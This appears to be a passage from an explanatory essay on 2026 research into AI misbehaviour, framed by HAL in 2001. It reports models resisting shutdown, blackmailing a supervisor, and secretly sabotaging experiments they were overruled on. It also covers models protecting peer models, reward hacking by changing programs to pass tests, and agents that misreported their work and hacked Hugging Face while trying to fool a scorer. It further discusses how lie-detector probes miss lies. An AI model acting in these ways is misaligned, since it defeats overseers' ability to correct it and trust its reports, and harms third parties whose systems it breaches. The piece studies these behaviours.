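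HAL's story has been simplified in the same way. Using the name only to mean a computer that turns on people leaves out the officials who gave HAL its orders and put it in charge of the hibernating crew's life support.

The two sides are partly talking about different stages of a debate. A film is most useful at the start, when it is hard to get people to listen to a warning, as it was with Ware's. Once officials are drafting rules, they need to know who left the connection open, who wrote the orders and who can overrule the system, and the villain's name is little help with that. Kirby adds that a warning from fiction has to frighten people about a possible future and also make clear that they have the power to prevent it. *WarGames* does both more easily than *2001*, in which Bowman learns about the secret only after everyone else on the ship is dead.

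## What laboratory tests of AI models show about deception and shutdown

HAL starts killing people after it learns that Bowman and Poole may disconnect it. Several groups of researchers have recently put AI models in a similar position by giving them a job to finish and evidence that somebody is about to switch them off. Some models resisted, but their behaviour depended heavily on how the researchers worded the instructions. A Duke University blog post (2026) about a related study plays on HAL's refusal to let Bowman back into the ship.

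### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, ran one of the simplest experiments. It assessed shutdown resistance, meaning that a system's behaviour in a test hinders people from switching it off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) calls the experiment the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far.

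Jeremy Schlatter and his colleagues had 13 models solve maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, each model learned that its next request would switch it off. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer more problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

The researchers then added instructions to comply with a shutdown. GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the researchers told the models to comply even if it interrupted their work, but to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

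Thorstad doesn't find the high initial rates surprising, because the researchers had asked for answers to maths problems and the models had no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. He adds that nobody would have come to serious harm in this test, and that after the first clarification the problem was largely limited to one of the 13 models.

In a follow-up, a Google DeepMind team told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. If fear of deletion had been driving the models, this explanation should have made them resist more.

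### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the best-known scenario of Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, a Claude model had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. HAL also discovers its planned disconnection by following a conversation it was not supposed to follow.

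The study covered models from many developers, and its other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of any Claude model, at 96%. The researchers designed the scenario to provoke blackmail, so the figure does not indicate how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Later work suggests that such behaviour needs a good deal of prompting. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes Google DeepMind research, published in March 2026, which found that much of the earlier blackmail and sabotage depended on prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the model's goal. Without that language, the risk fell to almost nothing, and the researchers noted that businesses almost never write such prompts.

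*AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in 35 scenarios and found that their rates of misbehavior differed widely. On average, Grok 4.20 misbehaved in 36.3% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 33.1%, while OpenAI's GPT models had moderately low rates. Rates were near zero in scenarios with neither a threat to the model nor an opportunity to respond to one.

### Newer models, and tests they recognise

Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. It thinks the older models misbehaved mainly because most of their alignment training consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own.

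Examples of a model declining to misbehave in similar scenarios lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the examples so that the model also explained its values, the rate fell to 3%. Conversations in which the model advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well, although they looked nothing like the test.

The perfect scores are less reassuring than they seem. The first model in the run, Haiku 4.5, often remarked that it was in a test, according to Anthropic's system card, a document describing the model's safety tests. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic declines to report the full results because it doesn't trust them to represent behaviour in a real crisis.

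Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), citing work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, warn in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Famous scenarios are especially easy to recognise. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the blackmail and espionage scenarios in 48 runs. No model did anything harmful, though some answers broke off before the refusal was complete. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

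Training a model on scenarios similar to those in a test can also improve its score without making it behave better elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after such training, but Anthropic found that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

Lynch and colleagues wrote new scenarios. In one, a model that runs experiments at a fictional AI company has objected to a planned experiment because it could remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. The project leader has overruled the model and restricted its right to post messages. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models.

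Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs. It did so secretly in 11 of them, for example by altering the experiment so that it had no effect and then reporting success. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference, in which a model blocked or changed the experiment without permission but told the team, was much more common. Every model did this in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

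These figures don't show which model is safest, because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenario while testing a few of the models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. With so few runs, the difference is almost no evidence of whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

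### How models treat other models

In *2001*, an identical computer on Earth reveals that HAL has made a mistake. Companies have similarly begun to use one AI agent to supervise another's work. Such checks are useful only if the supervising agent reports what it finds.

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, led a study of what AI models do when an honest report would get another model shut down. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that all eight models tested sometimes protected the other model by raising its marks, interfering with the shutdown or copying its files to safety. The researchers had told them about their past dealings with that model but had not asked them to protect it.

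Kahn reports that in 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 protected other models openly, refusing tasks that would lead to a shutdown and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31% of the time when another model was present, compared with 1% otherwise.

Researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford obtained a similar result with 17 models, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), a German news report. Agents sabotaged a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control runs. The researchers had asked them only to explore their surroundings, so an unfinished task can't explain the sabotage. The sabotage almost stopped when the agents were given a task unrelated to the shutdown, and became much less common when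 the researchers presented the shutdown as routine. An explicit ban worked only partly.

A teammate can also affect whether a model behaves honestly. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams and gave each agent a programming task that it could not honestly complete. For example, an agent had to write a program that correctly identified leap years, but one test wrongly required 1900 to be a leap year. The honest solution was to leave that test failing and explain why. An agent could instead cheat by making the program give the wrong answer for 1900. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without achieving the task's purpose.

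The researchers also scripted the single message sent by one member of each team. When this teammate said that it had cheated, 66.2% of the other agents cheated too, compared with 62.9% when it said nothing and 55.7% when it said that it had been honest. The honest example therefore changed behaviour more than the dishonest one. The dishonest message also claimed that everyone cheated on such tasks. Of the agents that cheated, 13.7% called cheating normal after that message, compared with 3.4% when the teammate said nothing. The agents had instructions not to discuss their tasks, but they did so twice as often when told that an auditor read the team's chat.

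In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) studied how five models treat other models in seven kinds of situation. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely to comfort an agent that expressed distress. The researchers claim to have measured only apparent concern, because considerate behaviour can have causes other than concern.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in the company's own tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

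Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Persistence makes an agent useful but can also lead it to ignore a restriction. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles and also keep it within its permitted limits.

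OpenAI has given outsiders little information to judge the decision by. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify them. More is known about GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model it was based on. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside the permitted limits and went ahead anyway.

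The Institute accepted that the model might have behaved differently because it detected that it was in a simulation, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. The problems OpenAI reported with GPT-6.1 Astra are less dramatic than HAL's mutiny but more likely to matter in everyday work, because a person who gives an agent a long task usually relies on its final report to find out what it did.

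### How well lie detectors work

A reliable lie detector would make that dependence less worrying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), who work at the Institute, tested several in *Did you lie?*. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, but it is hard to establish what a model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may just repeat the words. The researchers surveyed seven families of models that others had trained to lie and found little evidence that most of them believed anything different from what they said.

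They therefore trained 13 models of their own whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One of them assumes every user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when it translates a sentence into French, but answers no when asked whether it knows the user's sex.

Three of the detectors work without reading the model's reasoning. The Apollo probe checks the model's internal activity for signs of lying while it answers. The Did-You-Lie probe checks that activity when someone later asks the model whether it lied. The third detector checks the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions for unusual patterns. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared. Guessing would score 0.50.

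| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The detectors worked fairly well when the model was instructed to lie, but two of them were little or no better than guessing when it had been trained to lie. Another AI model that read the trained models' reasoning scored 0.82. The researchers warn that this score is partly a result of their method, because they had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

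Cooney and colleagues also corrected an earlier result for the Apollo probe. Its developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless answers. Their code had set the flagging threshold incorrectly, and with the error fixed, the probe caught 73.2%. If only one conversation in 10,000 were deceptive, as in the earlier example, more than 99% of the probe's flags would be wrong.

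Reducing false alarms can mean missing many more lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on agents that had falsified their work. The probe caught 56.8% of those runs when the researchers allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral steps, but only 18.9% when they allowed 1%.

### Which parts of the stories the tests resemble

These experiments most closely match Clarke's explanation of HAL, that it had orders it couldn't reconcile. The models in Palisade's test were given work to finish and warned that a shutdown would prevent them from finishing it. At first the instructions didn't say which took priority, and resistance mostly disappeared once they did. The programming tasks also contained a contradiction, since no correct program could pass every test, but those agents could honestly report the problem, whereas HAL's orders forbade it to tell the crew the truth.

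In another scenario by Lynch and colleagues, a model kept secrets on someone else's orders, as HAL does in Clarke's story. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a company founder who was closing his business. At his request, it wrote a reassuring reply to an investor that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and later removed the payment from the records. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In a different run, it warned the investors even though the founder had told it to stop.

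A simple calculation shows why even a harmless goal could make a system resist shutdown. Suppose that it values the outcome at *U* if it stays on and at *S* if somebody switches it off, and that the probability of being switched off is *p*. On average it can expect:

(1 − *p*)*U* + *pS* = *U* − *p*(*U* − *S*)

If *U* is greater than *S*, the result improves as *p* falls, so the system gains by interfering with the switch. HAL seems to fear death, but a system doesn't need that fear to have this incentive. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of this argument. He assumes, among other things, that the system's preferences depend only on results, not on whether it has tampered with the switch. Thorstad questions how widely such reasoning applies. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he tells it to.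 A system could similarly prefer to stay on unless someone asks it to stop.

HAL and Samaritan also have stable characters and pursue their aims for a long time, but the tests don't establish that AI models do. In *SchemeArena* (2026), four older models schemed in 74% to 81% of cases when researchers put an explicit long-term goal in the prompt. Some scheming occurred without one, but the goal made by far the largest difference. Gemini's apparent history in the fictional AI company also came from outside the model. Its instructions said that it had worked there for two months, and it learned about its earlier objections by reading old messages. A system with good enough notes might still pursue a plan for months, but the experiments didn't test this.

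The tests give even less support to the idea of a perfect imitator like the Thing. The lie detectors' poor results show only that some lies are hard to catch with particular methods. Researchers also have complete records of what the models did, and Gemini admitted its secret change when the project leader asked directly. But these experiments could never have revealed a perfect imitator. Cooney and colleagues had to confirm that a model was lying before they could use it to test a detector, so every liar in their study was one that somebody could already catch. Dr Copper had a similar difficulty, because he needed donors he already knew were human to make his serum.

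### Whether the models are only playing a part

Critics object that the scenarios are contrived. A real AI would rarely find evidence of its supervisor's affair an hour or two before that supervisor was due to switch it off. Thriller readers can guess what should happen next, and a language model trained to continue text may do the same. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, describes chatbots as playing roles. On this view, a model that begs to stay on is producing what a threatened character would say and has no lasting wish to survive.

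Several findings fit this explanation. Rates change sharply with the wording of the prompt, and models often remark that the situation looks like a test. The agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford study nearly stopped protecting their partners when they had something else to do. Song and her colleagues list role-playing among the possible causes of their results, along with patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real preference for preservation. She told Kahn that they don't know which is right.

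Song replies that the practical consequences are the same whichever explanation is correct, because a model that deletes a file while playing a villain has still deleted it. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied another model's files without permission when it ran in software that companies use for their agents. This makes it harder to blame the behaviour on artificial laboratory software, although the task was still invented.

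The reply is convincing about the damage but doesn't show how often it would happen. If a model misbehaves only when a situation resembles a thriller, ordinary office work may seldom trigger the behavior, and more careful prompts might prevent most of the remaining cases. A lasting preference for avoiding shutdown would be much harder to remove. The role-play explanation also leaves open where a model learned the role, which researchers can investigate by changing the stories in its training text.

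## Whether stories about hostile AI change how AI models behave

If a model that blackmails its supervisor is playing a role, it may have learned that role from stories like *2001*, in which case fiction meant as a warning helped produce the behaviour. Researchers have tested a broader version of this idea by changing the text about AI in models' training data. Such text affects how models answer questions about what an AI should do, but nobody has yet shown how much of the effect comes from fiction.

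### How a story could turn into behaviour

A language model first learns to continue text during pretraining, including some text about AIs that fight back when people try to disconnect them. In post-training, developers teach the model to act as a helpful assistant and tell it that it is an AI.

Suppose researchers put the model in Anthropic's blackmail scenario, where a supervisor is about to switch it off. The model has to predict what an AI would do next. If post-training never covered a situation like this, the model may default to the pattern it learned from stories. With access to an email account, it could send the threat instead of only writing it as a scene in a thriller.

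Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out this hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*. In his example, a model that learns to predict a blog post arguing that powerful AIs will probably have bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals itself. On this view, researchers' warnings about AI could add to the problem as much as Kubrick and Clarke's fiction. Turner called the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

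In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that stories about AIs rebelling could shape what models expect of themselves and so cause them to rebel. He named a section of the essay after HAL's refusal to let Bowman back into the ship. He also writes that a model might decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players. He doesn't think first principles make such outcomes inevitable, or even probable.

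Amodei also uses fiction to explain why a model might seek power. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system will conclude that it should seek it. He suggests that a model could instead pick up a power-hungry character from stories in its training data, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything the mastermind is trying to achieve. If he is right, training the model to have a different character might solve the problem, though this would be less likely to work on a system that had reasoned that it needed power.

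Melanie Mitchell, who studies human and machine intelligence at the Santa Fe Institute, is more confident than Turner. In an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, she says stories about disloyal AI are one reason models behave unethically in tests.

### Four versions of one model

The most direct test so far is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models behind leading chatbots are far larger. Each version was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the versions differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data.

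The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text and another on web text from which they had removed nearly everything about AI. They trained the remaining two on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's documents described AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described AIs behaving well. The invented documents included research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and summaries of film plots.

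The researchers then asked each version 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its own successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to the model's own values while appearing to follow those goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. Most of the questions came from articles and podcasts, and the invented documents described similar situations. The rest came from textbooks, and the researchers deliberately wrote no documents to match them.

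The table shows how often each version chose the bad option. The last column gives the result for the article questions after post-training, when the researchers also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% | 28% |
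| Ordinary text plus bad examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus good examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect. They also worked on the textbook questions, so the model had not simply memorised answers to situations it had read about. Bad examples raised the rate by only six percentage points on the article questions and did not change it on the textbook questions.

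Random guessing would pick the bad option half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% could reflect either a tendency towards treachery or a very poor grasp of the questions. The version trained on ordinary text was also the most likely to choose an answer because of its position. The researchers presented every question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%, regardless of its training data. Some of the gap between 45% and 31% may therefore come from difficulty with multiple-choice questions.

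Another of their experiments gives better evidence that bad examples matter. When the researchers saved the bad examples for the last 9% of training, the rate on the article questions rose to 67%, and when they used them in a short extra stage at the end, it rose to 74%. Guessing can't explain figures that high. These runs used only about a tenth as many invented tokens, so timing seems to have mattered more than quantity.

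### What survives later training

After identical post-training, the version trained on the good examples still chose the bad option much less often than the version trained on ordinary text.

Surprisingly, the version that had read bad examples throughout its training behaved better after post-training than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which makes it easier for later training to suppress. But the versions that read the bad examples late in training still chose the bad option 42% or 43% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

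The researchers also continued training the models on harmless material, such as programming exercises, to see whether their earlier behavior would return. An earlier summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that it did. In the later paper, the models mostly kept the rates they had after post-training. This change between drafts is a good reason to wait for other groups to repeat the work.

The post-training was also simpler than what leading companies use. It included no reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for attempts that succeed. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, not with deception or seizing power. More thorough post-training might remove more of what a model learned in pretraining. Pretraining was also too expensive to repeat several times for each version, so the researchers can't say how much the results would vary by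 chance.

### Reading about cheating

Anthropic researchers had already found that training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can change how the model behaves. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents, one describing Claude as often cheating to get a high score and the other describing it as never doing so. Neither set contained an example of a model actually cheating on a task. The researchers trained several models on each set, then tested them on tasks that encouraged cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults.

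The largest model's cheating rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after it read that Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% when it instead read that Claude doesn't. The rate for Haiku, a smaller model, rose from 4.1% to 7.2% in the first case and fell to 2.9% in the second. One of the other models did not cheat more after reading that Claude cheats, and the researchers don't know why.

The most serious kind of cheating in one programming test, replacing the code that graded the model's work, was very rare. Haiku tried this in 0.09% of cases after reading documents that said Claude cheats, compared with 0.02% without them. Realistic post-training brought the rate back to zero or nearly zero. Some smaller effects remained, including a slight increase in ordinary cheating that may be due to chance.

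Hu and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. They used up to 150 million tokens about one habit of one named AI, far more text than any film or novel provides. The documents also read like factual accounts of Claude, so a model might reasonably treat them as information about itself. There is less reason for a model to treat a story about HAL that way.

### Anthropic's explanation for the blackmail

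In May 2026 Anthropic said it had found the source of Claude's blackmail attempts in its tests. According to the report reprinted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" in a post on X. That description covers news stories and forum arguments as well as fiction. In its technical post, Anthropic refers specifically to science fiction but is less certain, saying that the model "most likely" learned from it what to expect of an AI.

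Some headlines omitted the doubt, including Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). They also omitted Anthropic's own role. The company had considered three explanations: its safety training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, another part of its training might have done so, or the safety training might have had gaps that left the model to fall back on what it learned in pretraining. Anthropic now thinks the gaps are largely responsible. On that account, the model learned the bad behaviour from stories, but the company had failed to teach it anything better for such situations.

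The first of Anthropic's two main pieces of evidence is a test in which an AI can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved fairly often when the AI in the scenario was named Claude, and more often when it had another name. Anthropic concludes that under another name, the model stopped acting as the character that safety training had improved and drew on a more general idea of what AIs are like. This interpretation is reasonable, but the test doesn't show where that general idea came from.

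The second comes from giving models better stories. Anthropic generated fiction about AIs that behave in line with Claude's constitution, the document that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Many of the stories showed only an AI handling a difficult conversation calmly, and none were about blackmail. They described the character's thoughts as well as its actions, so that the model could learn the reasons for a choice. In one experiment, training on a large set of these stories and documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut the rate of blackmail and other misconduct to between a third and three-quarters of the rate with the documents alone.

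This is good evidence that fiction in training can improve a model's behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that earlier fiction made the behaviour bad, because good stories might have reduced the blackmail even if the model had learned it from crime reports, office dramas or books about human blackmailers.

### Whether fiction is to blame

None of these experiments isolates the effect of hostile fiction from that of other writing about AI. To remove text about AI, Tice and colleagues deleted any document containing "HAL 9000" or "Skynet", but also any containing "OpenAI", "large language models" or "transformer", or combining a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous" or "kills". The model trained on almost no text about AI therefore missed technical papers, company news and safety research as well as science fiction. The bad examples that the researchers added also mixed factual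 and fictional styles.

The researchers tested fiction on its own, but only the friendly kind. One set of stories rewrote old books, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to give the characters a loyal AI companion. Another followed a virtuous being with an invented name through various times and places. Both worked much less well than documents that described an AI facing a specific dangerous choice. The researchers point out that a novel spends many of its words on scenery and other characters. Unlike the stories, the documents also resembled the test questions.

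If friendly fiction had so little effect, hostile fiction may have little effect for the same reasons. A paragraph explaining why an AI would resist shutdown might teach a model more than the whole script of *2001*, in which HAL gives its reasons in only a few lines. But Anthropic had better results with its stories. It used larger models, wrote stories that explained the characters' reasoning and measured behaviour differently, and any of these could explain why the results differed.

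In the discussion of Turner's essay *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*, a reader proposed training a small model on gloomy essays about AI or short stories about misaligned AI to see whether it became worse. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that mixing such text into pretraining would be more informative. Tice and colleagues have since done something close to this, but they didn't separate the stories from the essays. That would require training several copies of a model, each on the same amount of a different kind of text: hostile fiction, safety research, news or stories about human villains.

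### Rewards as another explanation

A model might also learn to misbehave because its training rewards misbehaviour. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks, and being switched off would prevent it from finishing, the model could learn to avoid being switched off without any exposure to stories about HAL. Anthropic argues that this did not cause the blackmail, because its models behaved better as reinforcement learning went on. But the training it describes used exercises that rewarded harmless behaviour, so the improvement doesn't show whether other rewards, such as those for completing programming tasks, had made an earlier model behave worse. Anthropic accepts that good stories and documents would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

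Pretraining text and the rewards given in later training can also act together to shape a model's behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes an Anthropic paper about models that learned to cheat on their training tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers added a line to the training instructions saying that this kind of cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that the model had learned from pretraining that those who cheat tend to behave badly in other ways, so learning to cheat led it to misbehave more widely unless the instructions presented the cheating as acceptable.

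If they are right, the model learns its first bad habit from the reward, and the text determines how it interprets that habit. Hu and colleagues saw something similar in a small additional experiment. They trained models in an artificial setting that rewarded cheating, and all of them cheated more. Those earlier trained on text about Claude cheating were much more likely to reason about how to get the reward. That text still influenced what they learned, even though ordinary training in between had made its effect almost invisible.

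### Removing the stories or adding better ones

One possible remedy is to remove hostile stories from the training text, which may reduce general ability only slightly. The filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests, against 49% for the unfiltered model. The larger drawback is that a model trained without any text about deceptive AI can't help researchers look for it or advise an official who has to write rules about it. The filtered model also scored higher than the unfiltered one on questions about traits such as narcissism, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to chance.

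A filter that catches every story about hostile AI also catches many other documents. This one removed more than 9% of the pretraining text. The deleted documents included a report of a public meeting on military ethics and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course. The filter would also have deleted any summary of *2010* that gives HAL's full name. A developer would want to keep such an example, because in that story HAL learns the truth and launches the ship knowing that it will be destroyed.

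Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Doing both reduced the rate of bad choices on the article questions to 4%, compared with 9% for good examples alone, but most of the extra benefit disappeared after post-training. Adding good examples also lowered average scores on the standard tests by two to four percentage points. Many of the good examples described an AI that considers doing something wrong and decides against it.

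A calculation with invented numbers shows why a small addition can have a large effect. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about an AI facing a choice like HAL's, and the AI behaves badly in 80% of those documents. Adding good examples equal to 1% of the collection adds ten for every 1,000 documents, so the AI now behaves badly in only 0.8 of the 11 relevant documents, or about 7%. Adding ten bad examples instead would raise the share only from 80% to 98%. Models don't simply copy such proportions, but the arithmetic may help explain why good examples changed the small model more than bad ones did.

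It also suggests that writers gain little by censoring themselves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Turner's essay objected that writers' silence would make little difference among trillions of other tokens. Another participant expected people to use the hypothesis as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI, by claiming that the warnings are the real danger. *Consider keeping your threat models private* advises withholding only threats that are highly novel, hard to think of or especially catastrophic. An AI that refuses to be switched off fits none of these descriptions, more than half a century after *2001* portrayed one.

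Developers can also keep the stories in the training data and teach the model how to regard them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) describes a method in which an automatic scorer rates text during pretraining. The model still learns from the undesirable passages, but the training steers it away from imitating them when people use it. The paper addressed problems such as toxic language, not hostile AI. Applied to *2001*, the method would let a model know what HAL did and discuss why, without treating HAL as an example to follow. According to *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, Turner's proposals included filtering and giving more weight to positive examples. Evidence since then favours the positive examples, which don't require anyone to stop writing about machines like HAL.

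## What happened when AI agents acted without permission in 2026

The company and the emails in Anthropic's blackmail test were fictional, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the real computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other intrusions that year, including one into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agents were all in tests or training, and nobody had given them permission to enter these systems.

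### An impossible test at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack began with ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a secret code. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran the test without the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model involved was a research prototype that the company had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

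Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not lead to the code. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. But they fetched software from a shared internal store, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task used the store to leave a note asking for help. Others found it and replied. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI models, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used the store as an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents had joined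 the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of the first note, the agents worked out how to calculate the secret codes without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these codes and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check their work and reject any code obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

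Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Others reasoned that Hugging Face might hold files from earlier tests that would reveal how the scoring worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins on the public internet. The next day agents got into the company's systems, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. They ran commands on 41 of the company's machines and copied four private collections of code. Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, and the investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

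### What the agents were after

According to OpenAI's report, the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scoring, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution.

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer in their written reasoning, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, and both were ways of trying to pass a test. The split is uncertain because an AI model sorted the reasoning into these categories and the investigators did not check its work in detail.

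People at Hugging Face saw no hostility in the attack either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction of it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. Chief executive Clément Delangue said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

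Hugging Face discovered the attack and reported it to the police before anyone at OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's report gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
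| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, but staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
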